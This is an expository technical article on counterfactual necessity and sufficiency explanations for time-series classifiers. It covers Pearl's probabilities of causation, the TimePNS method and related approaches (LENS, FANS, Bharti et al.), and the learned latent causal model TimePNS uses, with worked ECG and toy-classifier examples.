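# Counterfactual necessity explanations for time series models: local linearisation and the choice of replacement

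## How a classifier of time series is explained by changing its input

A time series classifier assigns a category to a sequence of measurements, such as a heart condition to an electrocardiogram, a sleep stage to a breathing signal, or a fault type to a machine's vibrations. Many such classifiers are neural networks, and a cardiologist or an engineer cannot tell from their parameters why a particular record got its label. Explanation methods are designed to explain individual predictions. A necessity explanation identifies the parts of the record without which the classifier would have predicted something else. Checking such an explanation requires removing a part, but most classifiers cannot run on a series with missing values. The removed values therefore have to be replaced, and other values in the record may have to change too.

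### Series, classifier and mask

A ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG) with twelve leads, sampled 100 times per second, is an array $X$ of $T = 1000$ time steps by $D = 12$ channels, or 12,000 numbers. Each lead is one view of the heart's electrical activity. In other series, the spacing between measurements may vary or differ from channel to channel. The position paper *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (2025) gives the range of this spacing as nanoseconds to several minutes.

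The classifier $F$ takes the whole array and returns one probability per class, say 0.90 for infarction and 0.10 for normal. The predicted label, $\hat y$, is the class with the highest probability. $F$ is already trained and stays fixed throughout. It is also a black box, so the explanation has to come from how its output depends on its input, not from its internal parts.

A mask $M$ is an array of zeros and ones with the same shape as $X$, where the ones mark the entries chosen as the explanation. In an ECG, the natural candidate is the ST segment, the short stretch between the sharp spike of a heartbeat and the rounded wave after it. When this segment sits above the baseline in certain leads, a physician suspects an infarction. The segment lasts about ten samples at this sampling rate, so a mask that marks it in three leads over ten heartbeats has about 300 ones among its 12,000 entries.

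### Removing a part and running the classifier again

Explanation by removal starts from a chosen part of the record. One puts other values in its place, runs the classifier on the altered record and compares the two outputs. With $b$ for an array of stand-in values and $\odot$ for entry-by-entry multiplication, the altered record is

$$X' = (1 - M)\odot X + M \odot b,$$

and the usual reading is the drop in the probability of the original label, $F_{\hat y}(X) - F_{\hat y}(X')$. Suppose that overwriting the ST segments takes the infarction probability from 0.90 to 0.35. The drop is 0.55 and the label flips. If overwriting an equally long stretch between heartbeats takes it only to 0.89, that stretch hardly mattered. One can also run the test the other way round, overwriting everything except the marked part, to find out whether that part is enough by itself (sufficiency) rather than whether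 the prediction needs it (necessity).

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 existing explanation methods fit this recipe and that three choices tell them apart:

- how to remove a feature: write in a neutral value such as zero, average over draws from some distribution, or train a separate model for each subset of features;
- which behaviour of the model to read, for instance its prediction for one record or its loss over a whole dataset;
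- how to turn the readings into a summary, for instance by removing features one at a time, or with the Shapley value of cooperative game theory, which averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features could enter.

The choices combine freely enough that Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods by mixing them. Two importance scores for the same record can therefore disagree with neither being a mistake, because one method wrote in zeros where the other drew from the training data. (Training a separate model is a more drastic option than the rest, since the retrained model is no longer the classifier whose prediction needed explaining.)

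They trace the common idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some circumstance is present with a case that lacks it and is otherwise the same. Keeping everything else the same is easy in a table of unrelated features, but it causes most of the difficulty with an ECG.

The gradient of $F$ instead measures how fast the output changes under an infinitesimal change in an input value, and this rate can be tiny even when the output depends entirely on that input. For example, suppose a classifier has a single input and gives the probability $p(x) = 1/(1+e^{-(10x-5)})$. At the record $x = 2$, the probability is 0.9999997 and the slope is about 0.000003, so a score based on the gradient alone is near zero. Yet changing $x$ to 0 lowers the probability to 0.007.

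A counterfactual example is a changed series, as close as possible to the original, that receives a different label. Such examples are easy to confuse with removal because the literature calls them counterfactual explanations. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys the algorithms that find them for time series classifiers. The basic version minimises a weighted sum of two terms, one that rewards the new label and one that penalises distance from the original. Native Guide, an early method for time series, instead takes a similar series from another class and copies its most informative stretch into the original. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) poses the same kind of problem for forecasting models. Its network outputs a minimally changed input whose forecast should fall within chosen bounds.

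*Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts "awake" from the breathing signal of a 60-year-old. Importance scores show which stretches of the signal counted towards that prediction. A counterfactual search instead finds a whole breathing signal for which the model would have predicted "deep sleep". Yan and Wang want this signal to be one that the same 60-year-old could have produced, because people can't act on an explanation that requires them to be younger.

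Removal tests how a chosen change to the input affects the output, whereas the search for a counterfactual example starts from a chosen output and tries to find a change that produces it. A successful search therefore does not establish that any part of the original input was necessary for the prediction. For example, an algorithm might flip an infarction label by adding an odd waveform to a lead that had played no part in the original prediction. This would not show whether the classifier would still have predicted infarction without the ST segment.

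### Structural causal models and the three steps

Running the classifier on an altered record shows what it does with that record, but not which altered record to use. Choosing one raises the question of what else in the ECG would have been different if, for example, the ST segment had been different. The standard tool for such questions is the structural causal model, which Pearl (2009) describes at length in *Causal inference in statistics*.

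A structural causal model has one equation for each variable it explains, which computes the variable from its direct causes and a background term, the noise, for everything the model leaves unexplained. Pearl's first example is a disease of severity $x$ and a symptom of severity $y$, with $y = \beta x + u_Y$, where $u_Y$ stands for all other influences on the symptom. The disease causes the symptom and not the reverse, so relieving the symptom does not change the disease, even though the equation can be rearranged as $x = (y - u_Y)/\beta$.

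The do-operator makes that reading precise. The intervention $do(X = x_0)$ holds $X$ at the value $x_0$ by replacing the equation for $X$ with the constant $x_0$ and leaving every other equation unchanged. $X$ then no longer depends on whatever used to determine it, and its new value carries through to everything that depends on $X$.

An intervention in this sense yields a distribution over a population, or an average. An explanation concerns one record that already exists. Pearl (2017), in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, draws the line with the salary of a man called Joe: given what Joe earns now, what would he earn if he had had a different number of years of education? His current salary is evidence about everything else that bears on his pay, and an average over the population throws that evidence away. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, gives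 a procedure in three steps that keeps it:

1. Abduction: use the observations to recover the noise, or a distribution over it if they do not pin it down.
2. Action: replace the equation of the chosen variable by the hypothetical value.
3. Prediction: recompute the remaining variables with the changed equation and the recovered noise.

A model with two variables shows the effect. Let $z_2 = 2z_1 + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean 0, and let the observed values be $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 2.5$. The abduction step gives $\varepsilon = 2.5 - 2 \cdot 1 = 0.5$. The action step sets $z_1$ to 0, and the prediction step gives $z_2 = 2 \cdot 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$. If the noise is instead drawn afresh, the average of $z_2$ under the intervention $do(z_1 = 0)$ is $2 \cdot 0 + 0 = 0$.

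A difference of half a unit in $z_2$ can change the conclusion. Suppose a classifier labels the pair "abnormal" whenever $z_2$ exceeds 0.3. In the counterfactual, $z_2$ is 0.5, so the label stays the same and the observed value of $z_1$ was not necessary for it. Using the average instead would give 0, which flips the label and leads to the opposite conclusion about the same record.

The procedure depends on having the right equations. If the true coefficient is 2 but the fitted model has 1.5, abduction returns a noise of 1.0 instead of 0.5, and the predicted counterfactual value doubles from 0.5 to 1.0. The error cannot be detected from the observed pair, because the wrong model, with its wrong noise, reproduces that pair exactly. Pearl points out that, in general, one must know the form of the equations and the distribution of the noise for such a counterfactual to have a definite answer.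 For nonlinear systems whose equations are unknown, the data usually do not determine that answer.

A further obstacle in medicine is that nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment. With a classifier $F$, one can run the original record and any number of altered ones, and compare the outputs directly. The uncertain part is the altered record itself, so a causal model is needed for the process that generates the data, but not for the classifier.

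### Why one value cannot change alone

In the two-variable model, the crudest way to remove $z_1$ is to set it to 0 and leave $z_2$ at 2.5. Under the model's equation, that pair requires a noise value of 2.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, this is five standard deviations from the mean, so such a record would practically never occur. If the classifier's threshold were 1 instead of 0.3, the crude edit would also lead to the wrong conclusion that $z_1$ had not been necessary. The edited pair would keep the label "abnormal" because $z_2$ has not changed, whereas the counterfactual pair, with $z_2$ at 0.5, would lose it.

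Values in real time series often depend on one another in this way. Consecutive ECG samples follow one another closely, so setting a single value to zero leaves a notch that no heart produces. Schlegel and Seidl mention an ECG with an abrupt peak as a typical implausible result of simple methods. Channels also constrain one another. In a standard ECG, lead I plus lead III equals lead II at every instant, because the three leads are voltage differences between the same three electrodes. Changing lead II alone breaks this equality and gives a record that a working machine could not produce. The classifier will still return probabilities for this record, but they may reflect how $F$ behaves on inputs unlike its training data (off-manifold inputs) more than the role of lead II.

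One remedy is to change hidden factors instead of the raw values. In a model where a few hidden factors generate the whole series, one can change a factor, compute its effects on the other factors and on later time steps, and convert the result back into raw values. Every channel and every later sample can then shift together.

### TimePNS

Ma, Shi and colleagues take this approach in *Beyond Sufficiency* (University of Bristol, July 2026), which introduces TimePNS, a method named after the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), one of Pearl's measures of causation. They argue that earlier explanation methods for time series mostly look for parts that preserve the prediction when everything else is removed, and so pick up segments that only occur alongside the decisive one. They again use an ECG as the example. During an infarction, the ST segment often rises in some leads and falls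 in the opposite ones, so both patterns predict the diagnosis. If a classifier relies mainly on the rise, masking the rise flips its prediction, but masking the fall does not.

TimePNS works in two stages. The first learns a model of hidden factors and a mask that preserves the prediction. The second intervenes on the factors one at a time, measures how far the probability of the original label falls, and uses those drops to refine the mask. Ma and colleagues claim that the method locates the decisive stretches more accurately than its competitors on synthetic data and improves the balance of sufficiency and necessity on real data. The only limitation they name is the amount of computation that so many interventions require.

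A score of this kind also depends on how the method computes the consequences of an intervention and on what replaces the removed part. TimePNS does not solve the equations of its learned model in full but approximates them by their tangents at the observed record, which is exact only where the equations are linear. An ST segment could be replaced with a flat line, a draw from the training data or a healthy heartbeat, and the classifier may respond differently to each. A large drop shows that the classifier's output depends on the ST segment under one particular way of changing it. In the patient, the infarction raises the segment, so flattening the trace does not treat the infarction.

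## What it means for part of a series to be sufficient or necessary

TimePNS uses terms from Pearl, who defined the probability of necessity, the probability of sufficiency, and the probability of both together for events such as exposures and illnesses. Ma and colleagues apply the same three terms to masks on a single record, where the terms have a different meaning.

### Pearl's three probabilities

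Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of causation*, starts from a standard that courts use: the plaintiff wins if it is more probable than not that the defendant's action caused the damage. Let $X$ be the possible cause and $Y$ the possible effect, each either true or false. Write $Y_x$ for the value $Y$ would take if one made $X$ true, and $Y_{x'}$ for the value it would take if one made $X$ false. In the notation of Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of causation: Bounds and identification*, the definitions are:

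- Probability of necessity: $\mathrm{PN} = P(Y_{x'} = \text{false} \mid X = \text{true}, Y = \text{true})$. Cause and effect both occurred; how probable is it that the effect would have been absent without the cause?
- Probability of sufficiency: $\mathrm{PS} = P(Y_x = \text{true} \mid X = \text{false}, Y = \text{false})$. Neither occurred; how probable is it that the cause would have produced the effect?
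- Probability of necessity and sufficiency: $\mathrm{PNS} = P(Y_x = \text{true}, Y_{x'} = \text{false})$. How probable is it that the effect would follow the cause both ways?

Suppose that 30 percent of a population fall ill if and only if they are exposed to a chemical, 10 percent fall ill in any case, and 60 percent never do. A coin toss decides who is exposed. PNS is 0.30, the share who fall ill only if exposed. Of the exposed, 40 percent are ill, and three quarters of those would have been healthy without exposure, so PN is 0.75. Of the unexposed, 90 percent are healthy, and a third of those would have fallen ill if exposed, so PS is 0.33.

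All the uncertainty in this example comes from not knowing which type a given person is. Pearl puts the probability on the unobserved facts about the unit, which he writes $u$. Once $u$ is known, $Y_x$ and $Y_{x'}$ are fixed and each question has a yes or no answer. Nobody can observe both values for the same person, however, so data on real events usually give only bounds on these probabilities. (Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, prove that their formulas give the tightest possible bounds for causes and effects with any finite number of values.)

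Pearl reads PS as a measure of whether some active process can produce the effect, and PN as a measure of whether alternative processes that could sustain it are absent. He thinks an explanation has to respect both. Oxygen was necessary for the fire in a room, but it is an awkward explanation of the fire. A shot fired from 1,000 metres rarely hits anyone, so its general tendency to kill is low, but that hardly excuses the shooter when it does hit someone.

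### The same names for masks

For a mask $M$ and one draw $b$ of stand-in values, TimePNS involves two altered records, one for each direction of the removal test. Let $K$ be the event that the label survives when one keeps only $M$, and $R$ the event that the label changes when one replaces only $M$. The definitions of Ma and colleagues then read

$$\mathrm{PS}(M) = P(K \mid R), \qquad \mathrm{PN}(M) = P(R \mid K), \qquad \mathrm{PNS}(M) = P(K \text{ and } R),$$

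where PS and PN are undefined if the event after the bar has probability zero.

The record is fully known and the classifier always gives the same output for the same input, so the probability now comes only from the random $b$, not from uncertainty about a hidden $u$. A PN of 0.9 for the ST segment is therefore a share of replacement draws, not a 90 percent chance that the segment "caused" the label, and it can change when the replacement distribution does. The joint event in PNS, which no one can observe in a patient, is directly observable here.

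TimePNS also departs from Pearl by comparing two altered records that differ everywhere, because each keeps the original values where the other has replacements. Pearl's two hypothetical worlds differ only in $X$ and its effects. Applied literally to the record being explained, Pearl's PN would be the unconditional rate $P(R)$ at which replacing $M$ changes the label $\hat y$ that the classifier gives the intact record. Definition 4.3 in TimePNS conditions on $K$ instead.

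How much does the conditioning matter? For the distribution that Ma and colleagues use, not at all. $K$ depends only on the stand-in values outside $M$, and $R$ depends only on those inside $M$. They draw each entry independently from a normal distribution, with the mean and variance that the training data have at that time step and channel. For a given record and mask, $K$ and $R$ are then independent, and whenever the conditional probabilities exist,

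$$\mathrm{PN}(M) = P(R), \qquad \mathrm{PS}(M) = P(K), \qquad \mathrm{PNS}(M) = P(K)\,P(R).$$

### Sufficiency of a part and necessity of the rest

For a fixed draw $b$, the part $M$ is sufficient if the record $M \odot X + (1-M) \odot b$ keeps the label $\hat y$. The complement of $M$, which is everything the mask leaves out, is necessary if replacing it with $b$ changes the label. Replacing the complement leaves $M$ in place, so it gives the same record. Hence, for every draw, **a part is sufficient exactly when its complement is not necessary**.

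Over the draws, the rate at which $M$ is sufficient and the rate at which its complement is necessary add up to 1, so measuring one gives the other. If keeping only the ST segments preserves the infarction label in 70 percent of draws, then replacing everything else changes the label in the other 30 percent.

The identity links a part to its complement, but it doesn't link the part's own sufficiency to its own necessity. Those two come from different altered records and can take any combination of values. Claiming that a mask is both sufficient and necessary means claiming that the marked part alone can preserve the prediction and that the rest of the series alone can't.

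### Two segments, two classifiers

Suppose a record has two segments, A and B, that each show a pattern typical of infarction, and nothing else in the record affects the label. The values that replace a segment show the pattern again with probability 0.1, independently for each segment. An OR classifier predicts infarction if at least one segment shows the pattern, and an AND classifier predicts it only if both do.

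Under the OR classifier, keeping segment A preserves the label whatever happens to B, so $P(K) = 1$. Replacing A also preserves the label, because B still shows the pattern, so $P(R) = 0$. PN is therefore 0, and PS is undefined because the event it conditions on never occurs. For the pair, keeping both segments preserves the label. Replacing both changes it unless at least one replacement contains the pattern, so the label changes with probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

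Under the AND classifier, keeping A and replacing B preserves the label only if B's pattern reappears, which happens with probability 0.1. Replacing A changes the label unless A's pattern reappears, so the label changes with probability 0.9. Replacing both changes the label unless both patterns reappear, so the label changes with probability $1 - 0.01 = 0.99$.

| Classifier | Part tested | PN | PS | PNS |
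|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | A | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| OR | A and B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| AND | A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| AND | A and B | 0.99 | 1 | 0.99 |

A is necessary for the AND classifier's output, but A's PNS is only 0.09 because A alone is rarely sufficient. A search for single segments with a high PNS would miss it.

PN depends on whether the draws are independent. Suppose the stand-in values come from whole training records instead, and one in ten of those records shows the pattern in both segments while the others show it in neither. Replacing A under the AND classifier still changes the label in 90 percent of draws. But keeping only A now preserves the label only in draws that have the pattern in B. Those draws also have it in A, so replacing A with them does not change the label. PN therefore falls from 0.9 to 0, although the classifier relies on A exactly as before. The plain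 rate $P(R)$ is safer to read because it stays at 0.9.

### Does the ECG example hold together?

In Ma and colleagues' infarction example, masking the rise of the ST segment flips the label, but masking the fall in the opposite leads does not. They also say that either pattern alone can preserve the prediction. It is not obvious that both claims can be true of the same classifier.

The sufficiency test for the fall keeps the fall and replaces the rise and the remainder of the record, and the label stays the same. The necessity test for the rise replaces only the rise, and the label flips. If the record consisted only of the rise and the fall, both tests would produce the same altered record for any one draw, and the two claims would contradict each other. When there is a remainder and both tests use the same stand-in values for the rise, the altered records differ only in the remainder, which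 is the patient's own in the necessity test and replaced in the sufficiency test. The patient's own remainder must therefore count against the diagnosis.

For example, such a classifier could add 3 points for the rise and 1 for the fall, subtract 2 for the healthy-looking remainder, and predict infarction if the total is above 0. Any replaced part contributes 0. The full record scores 2. The rise alone scores 3 and the fall alone scores 1, so either preserves the label. Replacing only the rise gives $1 - 2 = -1$, which flips the label, but replacing only the fall gives $3 - 2 = 1$, which doesn't.

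The other possible explanation is that the draws differ. "Can preserve" may mean only that the fall preserves the label in some draws, those in which the stand-in values for the rise happen to look like a rise. But if the series has no remainder beyond the rise and the fall, the rate at which masking the rise flips the label and the rate at which the fall alone preserves it must add up to 1. If masking the rise flips the label in 90 percent of draws, the fall alone preserves it in 10 percent, and a sensible sufficiency method would reject the fall without a necessity test.

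The example needs a rather special classifier, but not a fanciful one. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) report a case with the same structure in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, from a neural network trained to tell positive from negative film reviews. It correctly labelled the text "you better choose paul verhoeven even watched" negative. If every word except "choose" is replaced with a placeholder for unknown words, the label is still negative. But if only "even" is replaced, the label turns positive, although "choose" is still there. The other words must count against the negative label. The placeholder is always the same, so a difference between draws can't be the reason.

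Time series can also be redundant in a plainer way. Ma and colleagues used several methods to each select half of the time steps in one record from the Epilepsy dataset. All the selections preserved the prediction well. Yet removing the half chosen by TimeX, an earlier method that looks for sufficient parts, lowered the classifier's confidence by only 0.001, compared with 0.514 for its successor TimeX++ and 0.740 for TimePNS. By the complement identity, the classifier was nearly as confident with only the half that TimeX left out as with the full record. Ma and colleagues chose this single record as an illustration, but it shows that a sufficient mask can be almost entirely dispensable.

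### When two parts do the same job

Under the OR classifier, segments A and B each have a PN of 0. A list of necessary segments would therefore be empty, even though the prediction rests on these two segments. This is the main objection to measuring importance by necessity.

Philosophers call this problem overdetermination. Andreas and Guenther (2022), in *Actual Causation*, illustrate it with two neurons, $c$ and $a$, either of which can make a third neuron, $e$, fire. When both fire, $e$ would still have fired without either one alone, so the simple counterfactual test finds no cause. In Pearl's terms the zero is correct, because PN is meant to be low when an alternative process could sustain the effect. It means that the model could have made the same prediction without this part of the series, but a reader could wrongly conclude from it that the part played no role.

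One reply is to test dependence under a contingency, which means changing something else first. Had $a$ not fired, $e$ would have depended on $c$, and that hidden dependence makes $c$ a cause. Andreas and Guenther call such accounts "sophisticated" and count among them the definition of actual causes that Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, built on structural equations. For the OR classifier, one would first replace B and make sure that its pattern is gone. Replacing A then changes the label in 90 percent of draws instead of none. Segment A also passes Wright's NESS test, a test from legal scholarship that Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, compares with the structural definition. On the NESS test, a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

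However, many more parts then become causes. In the points example, if we replace the rise and the remainder of the ECG, the fall alone scores 1. Without it the total is 0, so the label depends on the fall. Ma and colleagues want an explanation to leave this pattern out. Whether an explanation should include it depends on which contingencies one allows, and the classifier doesn't determine that.

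Another reply is to apply the simple test to sets of parts. The pair A and B has a PN of 0.81 under the OR classifier, so a search over pairs would find it. A search over single parts would not, and TimePNS intervenes on one latent factor at a time. The number of sets grows quickly with the number of segments, and 20 segments already have 190 pairs and more than a million non-empty subsets. Any search over sets also needs some penalty on size, because adding an irrelevant stretch to A and B leaves PN at 0.81 and PS at 1. The full record always has a PS of 1 if PS is defined.

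Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, combine both properties in one objective with a cap on size. They work with average outputs instead of label changes. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the intact input, $f_S(x)$ its average output when one keeps the set $S$ and draws the rest from the replacement distribution, and $f_\emptyset$ its average output when one replaces everything. With $S_c$ for the complement of $S$ and $\rho$ for a distance between outputs, they define two gaps:

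$$\Delta^{\text{suf}}(S) = \rho\big(f(x), f_S(x)\big), \qquad \Delta^{\text{nec}}(S) = \rho\big(f_{S_c}(x), f_\emptyset\big).$$

$S$ is sufficient if keeping it nearly reproduces the original output, so that the sufficiency gap $\Delta^{\text{suf}}(S)$ is small. It is necessary if removing it brings the output nearly down to its value with no information about the input, so that the necessity gap $\Delta^{\text{nec}}(S)$ is small. Among sets up to a given size, the chosen set minimises $\alpha\,\Delta^{\text{suf}}(S) + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta^{\text{nec}}(S)$ for a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Neither gap can be negative, so if this sum equals $\epsilon$, the sufficiency gap is at most $\epsilon/\alpha$ and the necessity gap is at most $\epsilon/(1-\alpha)$.

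Let the OR classifier output 1 for infarction and 0 otherwise. Its output averages 0.19 when everything is replaced. Segment A alone has a sufficiency gap of 0 and a necessity gap of $1 - 0.19 = 0.81$, because B keeps the output at 1 when A is replaced. For A and B together, both gaps are 0. If the size cap allows two segments, the combined objective therefore returns both, which is the desired answer.

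Bharti and colleagues also show when a sufficient set and a necessary set must overlap. They call a set super sufficient if it stays sufficient whatever one adds to it. (The word "choose" in the film review is sufficient but not super sufficient.) Suppose a super sufficient set and a necessary set had no element in common. The complement of the necessary set would then contain the super sufficient set, so keeping that complement would give an output within $\epsilon$ of $f(x)$. By the definition of necessity, the same output would also be within $\epsilon$ of $f_\emptyset$. It cannot be that close to both if $f(x)$ and $f_\emptyset$ are more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so in that case the two sets must share an element.

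Their experiments use tables and images. One classifier detects haemorrhages in CT scans of the brain, and many scans contain several. The sufficient sets marked one or two of the haemorrhages, never all of them. The necessary sets covered at least part of every haemorrhage, and the sets from the combined objective looked almost the same. On 20 scans, common methods such as Integrated Gradients often found sufficient sets, but none found necessary sets. When a scan contains several haemorrhages, the classifier behaves much like the OR classifier, so a doctor who saw only a sufficient set might think the model had missed the other haemorrhages.

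Bharti and colleagues can call a set necessary even when removing it would not change the predicted label. With all haemorrhages removed from one scan, the model's output was about 0.64, which they count as success because the model gives the same output for the average image. At a cut-off of one half, the label would still be "haemorrhage", so TimePNS would give a PN of 0 to the set they call necessary.

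Their experiment with a smile detector shows that realistic replacements can restore the pattern they are meant to remove. The smile alone was sufficient for detection. But when they kept the rest of the face and had a generative model fill in the mouth, the new faces still smiled, because the dimples and eyes indicated a smile. Half of the generated faces stopped smiling only when they removed the dimples and eyes as well. A cruder replacement, such as a grey patch, might have made the mouth alone look necessary.

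### Definitions that use the same words differently

Watson and colleagues measure necessity in another direction. They draw altered inputs $z$ from a distribution that they call the context, and let $c(z) = 1$ if some condition holds, for instance that segment A has its original values. Their measures for an outcome $y$ are

$$\mathrm{PS}(c,y) = P(f(z) = y \mid c(z) = 1), \qquad \mathrm{PN}(c,y) = P(c(z) = 1 \mid f(z) = y).$$

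They liken PS to precision and PN to recall. PS is the share of inputs with the condition that get the label, and PN is the share of inputs with the label that meet the condition. In logic, "no label without A" and "whenever the label, then A" are equivalent, but their probabilities can differ. Suppose the context keeps each segment with probability one half and otherwise replaces it as before. For the OR classifier, a draw with A replaced loses the label with probability 0.41, while a draw with the label has A in its original state with probability 0.63. The redundant segment A therefore has a PN of 0.63 here, compared with 0 in TimePNS. The baseline for the 0.63 is 0.5, which any irrelevant segment would get because the context keeps it half the time.

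Watson and colleagues prove that, in their scheme, Pearl's PN is the sufficiency of the cause's absence for the opposite outcome. Pearl has no counterpart of their recall-type PN. Their algorithm, LENS, lists all minimal conditions that reach a chosen level of sufficiency and reports how many of the inputs with the label those conditions cover together. For the OR classifier, it could return A and B as separate sufficient conditions for the same label, which is perhaps the most readable answer to the redundancy objection.

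In Watson and colleagues' tests on credit and spam data, the feature sets from LENS had a higher PS at every size than the top features from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values. When the required PS was 0.9, the rule-finding method Anchors fell short on 14 of 100 credit applications and LENS on none. LENS optimises PS directly, so its higher PS is not very surprising. It also has to enumerate the possible sets, and Watson and colleagues say it can't handle images unless they are heavily simplified first. An ECG with 12,000 entries would need the same simplification.

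Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, object that neither PS nor PN alone can identify the right set. In their example, fuel, oxygen and heat together cause burning. Adding "ice cream sold out" to the set leaves its PS unchanged, and oxygen alone has the same PN as all three. The objection holds for the scores by themselves, but LENS would discard the four-member set because a smaller set already suffices.

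FANS scores a set of features by PNS. It treats perturbing the set as the cause and a change in the prediction as the effect. PS in FANS is therefore the probability that perturbing the set changes the prediction, given that perturbing its complement did not. This is what TimePNS calls PN, apart from the choice of inputs, and PN in FANS has the form of PS in TimePNS. PNS has the same form in both methods, but comparing their PS or PN scores by name would match the wrong quantities.

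FANS also resamples inputs that resemble the given one and perturbs those. Chen and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model that outputs 1 if $x_1 - x_2 > 1$ and 0 otherwise, with the input $(1, 1, 1)$ and zero as the stand-in value. The output stays 0 whichever features one sets to zero, so $x_1$ looks as irrelevant as $x_3$, which the model does not use. Among nearby inputs, however, perturbing $x_1$ can change the output, while perturbing $x_3$ never can. Because the score depends partly on these nearby inputs, a feature can receive credit even if removing it from the given input would not change the output.

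Chen and colleagues tested FANS on three image datasets and three graph datasets, but no time series. On the image datasets, FANS was 47, 29 and 26 percent better than the next best method on infidelity, which measures the error between the scores and changes in the model's output. Only one of the six datasets had a known correct explanation. FANS recovered 58 percent of that explanation in its top 12 features, while two other methods recovered 60 and 62 percent.

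Chen and colleagues also switched off parts of the method on two of the graph datasets. Without the necessity half, removing the selected features changed fewer predictions, which they attribute to redundant features in the selection. Without the sufficiency half, keeping only the selected features preserved fewer predictions. Given the swapped definitions, we would expect the reverse, so it is hard to say which part of the calculation produced the gain.

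## The learned latent process in which counterfactuals are computed

A mask replaces raw values, and replacing a raw value can change several hidden factors at once. Suppose two factors, $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, generate two channels, $x_1 = a + b = 3$ and $x_2 = a - b = 1$. Overwriting the first channel with 1 gives the pair $(1, 1)$, which corresponds to $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so editing one channel changes both factors. Setting $a$ to 1 and leaving $b$ alone changes both channels, giving the pair $(2, 0)$.

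This is why Ma and colleagues intervene on latent factors, which they assume are mixed nonlinearly in the raw values. These factors are unobserved, so TimePNS has to learn them from the records, and how well it does so limits the quality of the counterfactuals.

### How the model generates a series

TimePNS takes its latent model from IDOL, a method that Li, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identification of Temporally Causal Representation with Instantaneous Dependence*, introduced for learning hidden causes from time series. At each time step $t$ there is a latent state $z_t$ with $d$ factors, and

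$$x_t = h(z_t), \qquad z_{t,i} = f_i\big(\mathrm{Pa}^{\mathrm{lag}}(z_{t,i}),\ \mathrm{Pa}^{\mathrm{inst}}(z_{t,i}),\ \varepsilon_{t,i}\big).$$

The mixing function $h$ turns the state at a time step into the $D$ raw values of that step. The lagged parents in $\mathrm{Pa}^{\mathrm{lag}}$ are the factors at earlier time steps that directly affect $z_{t,i}$, and the instantaneous parents in $\mathrm{Pa}^{\mathrm{inst}}$ are the factors at the same time step that do so. The noise terms $\varepsilon_{t,i}$ are independent across factors and time steps.

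The latent process includes instantaneous parents because sampling is coarse. In an ECG sampled 100 times per second, any effect that takes less than 10 milliseconds looks simultaneous. Li and colleagues give the example of walking, where a model that ignores the link between knee and ankle at the same moment can generate a leg bent at an impossible angle.

Two neural networks connect the factors to the records. The encoder takes a record and returns a probability distribution over latent series that could have produced it. The decoder turns a latent series back into raw values.

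### Inverse mechanisms and residuals

The model contains no network for $f_i$ itself. Instead it has an inverse mechanism $r_i$ for each factor, which takes the current state and the recent history and returns the noise:

$$\hat\varepsilon_{t,i} = r_i(z_{t-L:t-1}, z_t),$$

where $L$ is the longest lag. Suppose that the second of two factors follows $z_{t,2} = 0.5\,z_{t-1,2} + 2\,z_{t,1} + \varepsilon_{t,2}$. Its inverse mechanism is

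$$r_2 = z_{t,2} - 0.5\,z_{t-1,2} - 2\,z_{t,1}.$$

With $z_{t-1,2} = 1$, $z_{t,1} = 1$ and $z_{t,2} = 3$, the residual is 0.5. This is the value required for abduction, so evaluating $r_2$ once completes the step for this factor.

The partial derivatives of $r_2$, which are entries of its Jacobian, show what the second factor depends on. The derivative is $-0.5$ for $z_{t-1,2}$ and $-2$ for $z_{t,1}$. The signs are negative because the inverse mechanism subtracts what the parents contributed. The derivative for $z_{t-1,1}$ is 0, so the earlier value of the first factor has no direct effect on the second, though it may still act through $z_{t,1}$. In a nonlinear network the derivatives vary from record to record, so an edge is absent from the causal graph only if the derivative is zero everywhere, not just in one record.

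The instantaneous part of the graph must not contain loops. IDOL ensures this by fixing an order in advance, so that within a time step each factor can depend only on lower-numbered factors. The encoder has to number the factors so that their dependencies fit this order.

### What each term of the training loss does

Ma and colleagues train this part of TimePNS by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{causal}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{rec}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rec}} + \lambda_{\mathrm{kld}}\big(\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{normal}}_{\mathrm{kld}} + \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{future}}_{\mathrm{kld}}\big) + \lambda_{\mathrm{sp}}\Big(\|J^{\mathrm{inst}}\|_1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\|J^{\mathrm{lag}(\ell)}\|_1\Big),$$

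where the weights $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms.

The reconstruction term penalises differences between the record and the decoder's reconstruction of it from the latent series. Reconstruction error affects the necessity scores because TimePNS compares the classifier's output on the original record with its output on a decoded one. If decoding alone lowers the infarction probability from 0.90 to 0.80, an intervention that changes nothing still gets a score of 0.10.

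The two divergence terms penalise the distance between the encoder's distribution and a prior, which is the distribution over latent series that the inverse mechanisms imply. With one lag, the prior density of a state is given by

$$\log p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}) = \sum_i \log p(\hat\varepsilon_{t,i}) + \sum_i \log\left|\frac{\partial r_i}{\partial z_{t,i}}\right|.$$

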